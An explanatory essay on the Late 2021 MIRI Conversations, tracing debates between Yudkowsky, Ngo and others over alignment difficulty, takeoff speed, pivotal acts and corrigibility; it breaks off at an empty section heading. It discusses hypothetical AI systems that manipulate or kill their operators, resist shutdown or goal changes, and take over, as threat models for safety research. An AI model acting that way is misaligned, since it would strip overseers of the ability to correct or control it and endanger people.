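# The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations: Why Leading AI Safety Researchers Argued at Length and Did Not Converge

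## The conversations, the people in them and what agreement would have looked like

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of debates about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, held mostly by text chat between September and November 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published them almost unedited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known writer, argued with researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and several smaller organisations. Everyone already believed that AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and most worked on preventing one. After some weeks of argument, they still disagreed about how hard prevention is, how suddenly the dangerous systems will arrive, and whether good behaviour in today's systems is much evidence about the behaviour of far more capable ones.

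### What MIRI published

MIRI opened private channels for the debates on Discord, a group messaging service, where a small audience of colleagues could read along. The published logs also contain summaries that participants wrote in shared documents, margin comments from others, some emails, and a few remarks added in November before release. Rob Bensinger of MIRI lightly edited the logs, fixing typos, moving some messages for clarity and removing the names of people who did not want to appear. In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, he credits Matthew Graves with much of the formatting.

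The logs began to appear in November 2021, and MIRI (2021) posted Yudkowsky's first exchange with Paul Christiano on November 22. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) described the release as still in progress. The last posts came out on February 28, 2022, as MIRI announced the following day. A public question session followed on March 2 on LessWrong, a forum where many people in this field write. According to the announcement, *AI views and disagreements AMA*, the researchers answered in a personal capacity. One reader at that session, titled *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, cited the forum's count of 198,846 words for the whole series.

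The dates of the exchanges come from the index that MIRI keeps:

| Dates in 2021 | Main participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 5–12 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How hard it is to align powerful AI |
| Sep 14 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How AI capabilities grow |
| Sep 14–15 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Christiano's 2018 article "Takeoff Speeds" |
| Sep 18–20 | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an advanced AI might think |
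| Sep 20–24 | Christiano, Cotra, Shulman, Yudkowsky | Trend lines and predictions of AI progress |
| Sep 23–Oct 2 | Open discussion | How to forecast technology at all |
| Sep 25 | Ngo, with replies | Ngo's own case for optimism |
| Oct 4 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Scientific reasoning |
| Oct 19–Nov 27 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; human intelligence |
| Nov 6–14 | Shah, Yudkowsky | Whether alignment carries over as capability grows |

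The series also includes an essay by Yudkowsky, dated October 19, against biology-based forecasts of AI, and a reply by Holden Karnofsky, dated December 23.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do most of the intellectual work humans can. The participants usually used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text-predicting model, as their point of comparison, though none of them considered it an AGI in this sense. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is very capable.

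Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. It is gradual if people can watch it happen over years and fast if it comes with little warning. MIRI also calls these "soft" and "hard" takeoff. *MIRI Conversations*, an entry in a Berkeley competition for explaining difficult texts, calls the camps gradualists, who expect continuous progress, and catastrophists, who expect a break somewhere around human-level AGI.

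Much of Yudkowsky's side of the debate assumes the need for a "pivotal act", in which one of the first groups to have AGI uses it to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. He told Richard Ngo that, in the best case, there would be three months to two years in which only a very few groups had AGI. After that, he said, so many would have it that one of them would destroy the world, by recklessness if not by intent. His standard example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He said he did not plan on this and used it only to indicate how drastic a sufficient act would have to be. Ngo objected that the framing assumed doom by default, but agreed to argue within it.

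A person's crux is a belief that, if changed, would also change their view on the main question. Ngo found one of his within 15 minutes. He had proposed that the pivotal act might simply be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can, and Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do this would already need extreme levels of alignment. If Yudkowsky is right, Ngo loses much of his reason for optimism.

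Finally, a prior is how probable a view seemed before some piece of evidence, and a likelihood is how probable the evidence is if the view is true. Bayes' theorem connects them, most conveniently in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood if the view is true ÷ likelihood if it is false)

Two people can therefore agree on a fact and still reach different conclusions, because they started from different odds or because they disagree on how strongly each view predicted it.

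### Who took part, and where they started

Yudkowsky opened the first session by saying he thought alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult". When Ngo summarized his view as being that alignment techniques will not be good enough, Yudkowsky objected to the word "will". He said that humanity was on course to miss survival by well over an order of magnitude, but that people could still change course. He did not give a percentage for this.

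His colleague Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, did give percentages, in a review of a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Carlsmith had estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of three premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
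2. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in ways nobody intended than to build ones that do and still look attractive to use.
3. The power-seeking systems, once in use, disempower humanity on the scale of an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith arrived at roughly 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a digest of his report. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, put the premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%, and said that even this seemed a bit low to him. Most of his hope was that the first premise would prove false because AGI would take longer than he expected. If the systems do arrive by 2070, his figures imply about a 90% probability of catastrophe. MIRI recommends Soares's comments as a good distillation of its leadership's views, so 77%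 is a fair indication of where Yudkowsky's side started, although the number is Soares's.

Ngo, who had recently moved to OpenAI, agreed at the outset that humans would find it very hard to align arbitrarily capable AI. He was more hopeful because he expected AI systems to be doing most of the work by the time the full problem arrived. He described himself as uncertain over a broad range of difficulty and gave no figure.

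Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. In MIRI's paraphrase, he thought that something like GPT-3 was already the essential technology of AGI and only had to be scaled up over the coming decades, with effects that would grow steadily and predictably. Yudkowsky argued instead that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that it would probably surprise the world when somebody did.

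Rohin Shah of DeepMind joined last, in November. He shared Yudkowsky's worry about consequentialism, which the participants use to mean searching for actions that lead to a chosen outcome, not the ethical theory. But he thought it "non-trivially probable" that such a search would end up serving a good enough goal without much effort.

The other participants had narrower roles. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had written the best-known forecast of transformative AI, which is based on "biological anchors", estimates of the computation used by brains and by evolution. Yudkowsky criticized that forecast in his October essay, and Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, wrote the reply. Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued with Yudkowsky about trend lines and the economic effects of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, commented on the summaries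 and had one longer exchange. Bensinger joined some of the discussions that he later edited. Most of the affiliations come from the Effective Altruism Forum's page for the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

### How the sessions worked

The first conversation, on September 5, is a good example of the format. Ngo and Yudkowsky typed for ninety minutes, took a break of about half an hour, and typed for another ninety minutes, finishing at 11:30 p.m. Ngo's time. Soares moderated, mostly letting them talk and occasionally suggesting what the crux of their disagreement might be.

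Three days later Ngo circulated a summary of both positions for correction. This was useful, for example in the quarrel over the word "will". Ngo added "on our current trajectory", Yudkowsky accepted it, and what had looked like a prophecy became a conditional forecast. But the correction went mostly in one direction. During the first session Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to summarise Ngo's position, and Yudkowsky replied that he was not sure he could do so without producing a straw man. Ngo ended up writing both halves of the summary himself. The most obvious gap in the procedure, it seems to me, is that nobody at that stage had checked whether Yudkowsky could state Ngo's view in a form Ngo would accept.

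Yudkowsky found a different fault, which he described in a note added on November 6 that now opens the series. He wrote that he had arrived with guesses about Ngo's sticking point and things to say about them, while Ngo had arrived with questions. On rereading, he thought his answers looked evasive. He wrote that it would have gone better if both had stated their positions first, though he called the mismatch a minor hiccup. An outside reader made a similar complaint in the notes on Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, finding that the September 14 conversation had too much debate about how to reason, too few statements of what Ngo himself believed, and too little intervention by Soares. Ngo did not set out his own case until September 25, almost three weeks in.

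In the same note, Yudkowsky asked anyone summarising the dialogue not to present any one argument as his main one, and to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". He explained that he chose his arguments to suit the person he was talking to, and that a different person would have heard different ones. The request came up in November, when Shah circulated a draft summary that used the phrase "main argument". Shah agreed to change the wording but said he would still like to know what the main argument was, if there was one, because it would help him and his readers orient themselves. The request is reasonable as a rule for quotation, but it makes Yudkowsky's view harder to test, since a reader who finds one of his replies unconvincing cannot tell how much of the view depended on it.

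### The precedent of 2008

Yudkowsky had already had a long public debate of this kind in late 2008, when he and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a scenario known as "foom". According to Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual transition resembling the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which Häggström (2013) describes as 730 pages long, collects the posts, including guest contributions by James Miller and by Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 conversations.

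The exchange did not end in agreement. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* reports that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and that Hanson wrote a further post in 2014. The two had also tried to work out why they differed. Their book includes chapters by Yudkowsky called "True Sources of Disagreement" and "The Mechanics of Disagreement", and Hanson's concluding chapter is called "What Core Argument?".

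Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson came up in the first half hour of his 2021 discussion with Ngo. Yudkowsky said Hanson would not have expected something like GPT-3 to exist, because Hanson thought AI would need separate training in many domains. He added that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position was. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson, but counted it as some evidence against Yudkowsky in their current disagreement, because GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks without seeming to pursue goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a complicated case, a mass of memorised shallow patterns. Nobody had written down in 2008 what a system like GPT-3 would show about goals, so in 2021 each of them could interpret it in his own way.

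### Three things convergence could mean

Even if neither side gives in, a debate like this can bring people closer to agreement in at least three ways, each of which can happen without the others.

The most familiar form of agreement is closer probabilities: two people each put a number on the same claim, argue, and find that their new numbers are closer together. Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and Soares's was 77%, or odds of about 3.3 to 1. These odds differ by a factor of roughly 64, so moving Carlsmith all the way to Soares's figure would take evidence about 64 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. An observation three times as probable would be quite strong by the standards of this subject, and it would take about four of those, all independent of one another. Weeks of conversation rarely provide that much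 evidence unless one party has overlooked an argument altogether. Any movement would also be hard to measure, because Yudkowsky, Ngo and Shah all began by stating their views in words rather than numbers.

People can also agree on what the crux is without either side changing its view. On September 5 Soares proposed that the crux was whether systems capable of a pivotal act would by default use their outputs to optimize the future, unless somebody did significant alignment work to prevent it. Ngo accepted this as a crux for the particular act of doing better alignment research, and perhaps for a few others, but not for all of them. An apparent crux can also turn out not to be one, which is some progress but leaves the real crux unidentified. In November Shah wrote that the ability of narrow AI to do alignment research seemed like a major crux, but after some discussion of what the research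 would concretely consist of, he concluded that it was not.

The third possibility is an agreed test, a future observation that both sides accept in advance as evidence for one view over the other. How much a test can settle depends on the probability each view gives to the outcome. If one view gives an event a probability of 30% and the other gives it 10%, the event happening shifts the odds between them by a factor of three. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift the other way by a factor of only about 1.3, so such a test may well settle very little. By the end of the series, Christiano had worked out terms for a bet with Yudkowsky on whether AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. MIRI presented the bet as reflecting their different views on how continuous and predictable AI progress is and how soon AGI will come. The result could count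 for or against a gradual takeoff, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether a medal-winning system was aligned.

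## Ngo and Yudkowsky on whether AI could do alignment research before it is dangerous

The participants first argued about whether an AI can excel at mathematics or science without also having goals in the world. On September 5, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Ngo's suggestion that AI might make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Ngo reasoned that a system trained mostly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery humans use to pursue goals. He thought people might therefore build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are far less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to act on them over long periods. In his view, such an AI could do the hard part of alignment research before any AI could take over the world.

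Yudkowsky replied that asking an AI to solve alignment is more dangerous than asking it to engineer nanomachines, because the task requires an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail. He also rejected Ngo's distinction between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world. He said that every output of an AI affects the world, and that calling a task intellectual does not make a powerful unaligned mind safe.

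### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky described hard problems as searches. The system looks for an input that leads to a result with a high score, which can be written as:

choose x so that S(R(x)) is high

Here x is a possible action, R(x) is what would happen if the system took it, and S is the score of that outcome. In chess, x is a move, R(x) is the position it leads to, and S is the chance of winning from there. Taking over the world has the same form, except that x can be any output and R covers events on the whole planet. This kind of search is the consequentialism that worried Yudkowsky.

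A chess program shares this form with a takeover but threatens nobody, so the form alone can't make a system dangerous. Yudkowsky used the example of cars to argue that training a system for one task can also give it the ability to do others. A system trained to drive red cars very well will learn almost the same patterns it would need to drive blue cars. You may be able to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but you can't keep it from having the ability just by never showing it one. He thought research, engineering and taking over the world share deep problem-solving patterns in a similar way, and he cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favored human ancestors who were good at chipping flint handaxes and scheming against one another, and the genes that spread as a result also enable people to build nuclear power plants.

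The example explains Yudkowsky's claim but doesn't establish it, because science and takeover might be as closely related as red cars and blue cars, or as distantly related as chess and cars. Ngo asked what the tasks have in common. Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining this to people, and that it might take homework exercises to see it. He argued instead that people are biased, because someone who doesn't know how two abilities work will imagine them to be more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also lead people to lump abilities together because they occur together in humans. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that a person who knew nothing of eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear. So the argument from bias doesn't help either of them much, since it doesn't show which mistake is larger.

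Ngo had specific reasons for thinking the abilities can be separated. Genes can carry very little of what parents know, so every human has to learn nearly everything again, and this "genomic bottleneck" favours brains that can learn anything. Neural networks face no such limit. Humans also evolved in places where they had to spend all day surviving, whereas an AI could spend its whole training on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted both points but disputed Ngo's suggestion that humans want power mainly because seeking it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. Ngo conceded that this was not the only reason.

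### Theorem-proving

Ngo then asked about an AI that learns to prove theorems, perhaps by having one system set problems for another to solve. He expected it could far exceed human ability without acquiring goals about anything outside mathematics.

Yudkowsky was more receptive to this than his general position might suggest. He replied that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. But a machine might combine a vast number of shallow patterns with an outer search like that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and the search would not need to reflect on itself. He gave the example of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. No theorem is known to save the world, but if a machine-checkable proof of this one somehow would, he thought there would be a plausible though uncertain way to build an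 AI that finds the proof without killing anyone. He said he would then switch to that line of research at once.

Ngo and Yudkowsky were, however, picturing slightly different machines. Ngo meant a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do, while Yudkowsky meant one that never reaches human depth and makes up for it with memory and search. Yudkowsky also thought that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world if it had trained only on subjects like mathematics. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

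Ngo argued that evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science and a great deal to optimise them for gaining power. He concluded that an AI that matches Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one that matches humans at taking over. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but added that anyone who does not know what the two abilities have in common would overestimate how far one can improve an AI's scientific ability without also improving its ability to take over.

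### Why science is harder than mathematics

After the break, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict why he considered science so much thornier. Ngo guessed that humans have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky accepted that and added two more differences. A scientist makes up hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science has to model the real world. A scientist also designs experiments, looking for an arrangement of equipment whose results depend on which hypothesis is right. In the notation above, x is the experiment and S is how well its outcome separates the hypotheses, so the AI is already choosing actions by their consequences.

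Ngo replied that an AI can model the world to different degrees. Data from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is very different from what someone sees and hears while moving around in a body, and an AI might learn a lot from such data without ever representing that it is an AI in training. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only studies data it did not help produce might be less dangerous than an active experimenter, though more dangerous than a theorem-prover. But training might produce an active experimenter anyway, if that happened to be a simple solution, and he knew of no pivotal act that requires only analyzing other people's data. He also thought that how much influence an AI has on the world matters less than what it needs to have any influence at all, just as making a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would be nearly as hard as making millions.

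Ngo's most concrete proposal was an agent that trains on experiments lasting hours or days. It would be very good at these but lose track of its work over a week or a month, because it had never needed a long-term memory. Yudkowsky called limits of this kind an obvious precaution but thought they would not be enough. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained on sequences of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising, and Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one. At those ratios, an agent trained on one-day experiments would keep track of its work for ten or a hundred days, and a hundred days is long enough for quite an elaborate project.

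### The cat and the visual cortex

On September 8 Ngo asked where in a brain the consequentialism is supposed to be. He said the visual cortex does impressive work, but it recognises patterns and doesn't seem to search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that no animal is only a visual cortex. A whole cat finds movements that end with a caught mouse, and it finds different ones when the mouse runs another way. Yudkowsky takes reaching the same result from many starting points as the sign that something is selecting for that result.

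Ngo suggested that most of this must happen between the visual cortex and the motor cortex. Yudkowsky thought it was harder to locate. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and on the next hunt it may run through the adjusted habits without searching for a plan at that moment. The habits all lead towards the mouse because of how they were formed. Somebody who inspected the neurons one by one could fail to find a search in any of them, even though the cat catches mice. If this is right, failing to find a planner inside an AI is weak evidence that the AI doesn't pursue outcomes.

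Yudkowsky took the idea further with an imaginary time machine that has no mind and emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips existing later. If killing its builders leads to more paperclips, the machine's output kills them. He concluded that the danger comes from the search being strong and effective, regardless of how the thinking works.

The time machine is convincing as a limiting case. The open question is how closely an AI a little beyond human ability would resemble it, and Ngo wanted to talk only about that kind of AI. He agreed that at the limit one has to reason from the task and can't say much about how the system does it. But he thought the inner workings of the first systems able to do research beyond human ability might still matter a great deal, and that training could influence them. Yudkowsky answered that the deviations from consequentialism so common in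 humans already start to fade around the level of Einstein or John von Neumann, and that a pivotal act requires something noticeably better than a human.

### A planner that only answers hypothetical questions

Ngo then described a system that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan but doesn't carry it out. In his example, people ask it only about hypothetical situations. The system has to reason about consequences to plan, but Ngo distinguished this from trying to bring consequences about. In his later summary, he defined consequentialism as having problem-solving skill and using it to choose actions that achieve goals, and the planner meets only the first condition.

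Yudkowsky granted that this was a coherent thing to build and that it might be somewhat less dangerous, but he made several objections. Training a system on hypothetical cases doesn't guarantee that it will be concerned only with them, just as natural selection for reproduction did not produce humans whose explicit aim is to reproduce. A plan that would kill or corrupt the operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the real people who read it. And if someone describes the real world to the planner as its next "hypothetical", it becomes the dangerous system without any internal change. Soares raised an objection he expected from readers, that writing a plan down is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from executing its plans.

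This is a good argument that the planner would be dangerous if careless people used it. It doesn't show that the plans would be directed against the people who asked for them, which is what matters if careful researchers ask the planner for help with alignment. Part of the work of finding a plan goes into solving the problem, and part could go into manipulating the people who will carry the plan out. Ngo next asked whether training could tilt a system towards spending 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on the manipulation. He had in mind, for instance, agents that may only output a short, high-level description, which leaves little room for manipulative detail. He didn't claim that the AI itself would recognise solving the problem and manipulating people as two categories. He said that humans have no fundamental division between moving around and thinking either, yet evolution has left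 a significant split between them.

Yudkowsky replied that a system which designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. To be safe, the share would have to be so small that the system never completes the thought. For example, if an AI does a thousand days of human thinking in one day, 1% of that is ten days of thinking about how to get rid of people. He also doubted that the two kinds of thinking would be separate, since to the machine, making paperclips and deceiving a bystander are both just outputs that lead to paperclips. Short plans didn't reassure him either. He could easily write a program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, and it would be safe but useless. Finding a short plan that works would take a great deal of accurate reasoning about the world, and the danger is in that reasoning.

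Yudkowsky took the 1% literally, as a time budget, and on that reading his answer is strong. Ngo seems to have meant more loosely that training can make one tendency much weaker than another, and nothing in the exchange shows that one part in a hundred is the limit. Ngo later summarized Yudkowsky as saying that "no training regime" produces such a system, and Yudkowsky narrowed this to the training regimes that people will come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroys the world. His claim was therefore about how much time there will be, and events could overturn it more easily than a claim about what is possible.

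### Obedience, and Soares's laser

At the end of the first session, the two had briefly discussed a different way to make AI safe, which was to train it to be obedient. Ngo thought a mind could have obedience as its rough goal as easily as it could have paperclip-making. If training rewarded obedience across a large amount of data, he expected it to become about as strong a constraint as the human survival instinct. He considered that imperfect but a pretty good start.

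Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct to obey as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, since humans have no such instinct. He argued that optimising hard for something produces traits that correlated with it during training, and that the correlation may not hold later. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them aim for it. That is a real difference between the two cases if an AI already understands what obedience is by the time people train it to obey. Yudkowsky also argued that rules work badly in a complicated world, because a rulebook detailed enough to be effective would be unmanageably long. Tallinn, reading the log later, suggested that people accept this drawback because agents who follow rules are easier to trust. When the session ended, Yudkowsky named obedience as a topic they could resume,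 but Ngo opened the next session with a different question, and the two never properly finished this discussion.

Soares returned to a closely related matter in notes he circulated on September 12 about corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resistance. He started with plans whose steps work against each other. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange and gained nothing. A plan that can steer history to a narrow target has to avoid such losses, and its parts have to work together like the photons in a laser beam.

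The plan also has to correct for obstacles, refocusing the beam if there is fog and redirecting it if there is a mirror. But people who shut the AI down scatter the beam as fog does, and people who change its goals deflect it as a mirror does. A corrigible AI would therefore have to correct for every disturbance except these few, which Soares called a very unnatural thing to ask for. He added that the mathematics connecting effective plans with coherent preferences implies that the laser points somewhere, but does not show where.

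Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY" and said it conveyed why corrigibility conflicts with powerful planning, rather than just being a missing feature. He described workshops where people spent days proposing systems that would let someone press the off switch without also steering that person into pressing it, and every proposal failed. These failures are some evidence that no such system exists, but well short of a proof. The analogy also assumes that the plan's target leaves out the operators. If the plan also aimed to keep the system under their control, a shutdown would not be like the fog in the analogy. Whether training can instil such an aim is the question about obedience that the two had dropped.

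Soares suspected that Ngo followed the whole argument but drew a different lesson from it. Yudkowsky concludes that people had better learn to handle lasers. Soares thought Ngo might instead conclude that they had better save the world without lasers, and might count AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold as signs that they can. Soares expected a "phase shift" to laser-like planning before anything saved or destroyed the world. He said almost none of his own work went into aligning the shallow systems that exist before that shift.

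### How much is enough?

Nearly every time Ngo described a limited and fairly safe AI, Yudkowsky asked which pivotal act it could perform. He said at one point that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo never had an answer that satisfied him, and complained that the framing "builds in doom by default". Under that framing, an AI that cures diseases or speeds up research by half counts as a failure unless somebody also does something drastic with it. Ngo expected the first such systems to produce great wealth and many scientific advances, in a world that had begun to take AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that would destroy the world if someone turned it up.

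On September 8, Ngo suggested two other acts. AI could help monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could produce arguments and demonstrations of the danger compelling enough to scare leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky replied that any politically feasible level of monitoring would fail once the know-how had spread. He also said that producing such compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst thing to ask of an AI whose alignment was in doubt.

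In a document he circulated on September 25, Ngo tried to gauge the political difficulty of several AI policies by comparing them with past efforts. He guessed that keeping every country except the US and China from leading in AI would take those two about as much competent effort as banning chemical and biological weapons took. He guessed that banning AIs above some level of autonomy would take about as much as fighting climate change, and a joint US–China project about as much as the Apollo programme, which cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars. He called these "wild speculations". Yudkowsky thought the first guess was wholly false. People found chemical weapons awful and made little money from them, while AI is profitable, so he expected that stopping other countries would take an effort closer to the First World War, including threats of force against former allies. He also found it odd that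 Ngo rated the joint project as the hardest, since only two countries would have to agree to it.

Shulman then pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. He estimated that if the world lost ASML, it would fail to rebuild that capacity within two years but succeed within ten. Yudkowsky said this sounded reasonable and updated somewhat. He now thought a lock on AI chips might be possible with a First World War level of cooperation, rather than the Second World War level he had previously had in mind. Shulman still agreed with him that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons.

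When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again on October 4, Ngo pointed out that a pessimist in the 1930s would have called the actual history of nuclear weapons insanely optimistic. Yudkowsky agreed that it had gone surprisingly well, but said that nuclear bombs don't produce more and more gold as you turn them up until they ignite the atmosphere at some unmarked point. He accepted that if an AGI lacked that property, governments that controlled all the training chips might keep it locked up for seven years. He took the seven years from an OpenAI estimate Ngo had cited, that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given task 44-fold in that time. At that rate, the computation needed halves about every 15 months, so a treaty that limits chips would become steadily easier to evade.

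Ngo admitted that this was a weaker area for him. He had said in September that he would rather discuss cognition than geopolitics, and when the discussion ended on October 4, he thought his next step was to develop concrete governance plans, which he expected to take a long time. Soares named two cruxes that evening. One was whether "deep generality" is a good concept and would quickly take AI systems from harmless to frightening. The other was how easily politics or harmless AI could end the period of danger. Most of the September sessions had been about the first, although the second determines how capable the AI has to be.

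### Ngo's own case

The document of September 25 opens by observing that AI systems had met one grand challenge after another while being much narrower than people expected. The program that mastered chess was useless for anything else. More flexible methods succeeded at Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding, but the resulting systems were still narrow. Ngo expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

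Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and thinking deeply, which Yudkowsky treated as different things. Ngo argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and that if the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually forms a model of the world. Yudkowsky agreed with the first half of this argument, but replied that one could believe it and still doubt that systems built like GPT-3 would keep getting deeper until they matched humans.

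Ngo then imagined an AI trained only to answer questions, which it does as well as a human. He claimed that getting it to match humans at acting in the world would be much more like teaching chimpanzees science than like teaching an adult human a new subject. In his view, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence but did not evolve to apply it to science. Beth Barnes, who was commenting on the draft, found the analogy unconvincing because predicting the world and influencing it seem much more alike than living among other chimpanzees and doing science. Her objection is fair, since someone who can predict the results of several actions needs only a preference among those results to choose an action. Yudkowsky asked again which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world.

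Ngo also said where he expected the danger to come from. He distinguished three ways of training AI:

| Training | What the AI learns from |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised | Predicting text, code, books and videos |
| Reinforcement learning on bounded tasks | Rewards, often from human feedback, for doing limited tasks well |
| Open-ended reinforcement learning | Rewards for achieving long-term goals in rich environments |

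Most of Ngo's probability of catastrophe came from open-ended reinforcement learning, which he thought was a long way off because feedback on long-term goals arrives slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to create. He expected AIs trained on bounded tasks to have changed the whole strategic situation by then. Yudkowsky agreed that there were still "years, plural". He disagreed that the environments would be hard to create, since posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving one. He also remarked that in Ngo's picture, the AIs were safe because their tasks were bounded, and little or not at all because of the human feedback.

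At the end of the document, Ngo wrote that the political efforts he had listed were too large to justify his initial optimism about AI governance. He had also found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected, but on balance he now thought the risk from AI was higher than before.

### What GPT-3 was evidence for

Ngo's optimism about GPT-3 depended on how it had learned to reason. He would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had learned to reason only after reinforcement learning in complex environments. Yudkowsky took GPT-3's lack of agency as a sign that it was missing something. He suspected that "Stack More Layers", his name for making such networks larger, would not lead to a true AGI, because training had not given GPT-3 sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns. He thought the system that kills everyone would more likely resemble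 MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that, unlike GPT-3, can be run at a greater search depth.

On October 4 Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had made something like a prediction of it, and said Christiano's view seemed close to Amodei's. Yudkowsky also took it as evidence that AI was advancing faster, and that producing text takes shallower thinking, than he had expected. The second conclusion weakens the first, because if GPT-3's task was shallow, doing it well shows less about how close the deeper abilities are.

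Ngo tried to give the word "shallow" a testable meaning. He expected narrow AI to do science better than a village idiot before AGI arrives. On Yudkowsky's own account, village idiots are general intelligences and not very different from Einstein, so Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of narrow AI fell in the small gap between the two. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limit was below the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction, and they looked for an experiment to test it.

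Ngo proposed giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and then asking them and GPT-3 simple questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and that a fair comparison would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them. Ngo then asked about a future model that could hold its own in debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that if it was only repeating arguments from the internet, it would still be unable to do science. He thought many published papers weren't real science either, so peer review couldn't serve as a test. Ngo said this made it harder to find tests on which they had opposing predictions.

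Yudkowsky was more definite about nanotechnology. He said that inventing it would require throwing away the generalisations behind one's earlier answers and finding new ways to represent a problem, in areas where simulating a billion training examples is impractical. He asked why an AI that could do this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or the AI itself. Ngo found parts of this persuasive. He became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp break, but he also came to expect AGI to take longer, leaving more time to do useful things with narrow AI.

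Yudkowsky also considered how he might be wrong. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable and correct science papers, and mostly sure that a scaled-up GPT-5 of the same design would not either. If people five years later found some way to produce such papers using shallow systems, he thought those systems would probably have picked up enough shallow pieces to add up to something deep. He could not absolutely rule out a scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would surprise him.

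### Mathematics and automated alignment research by 2026

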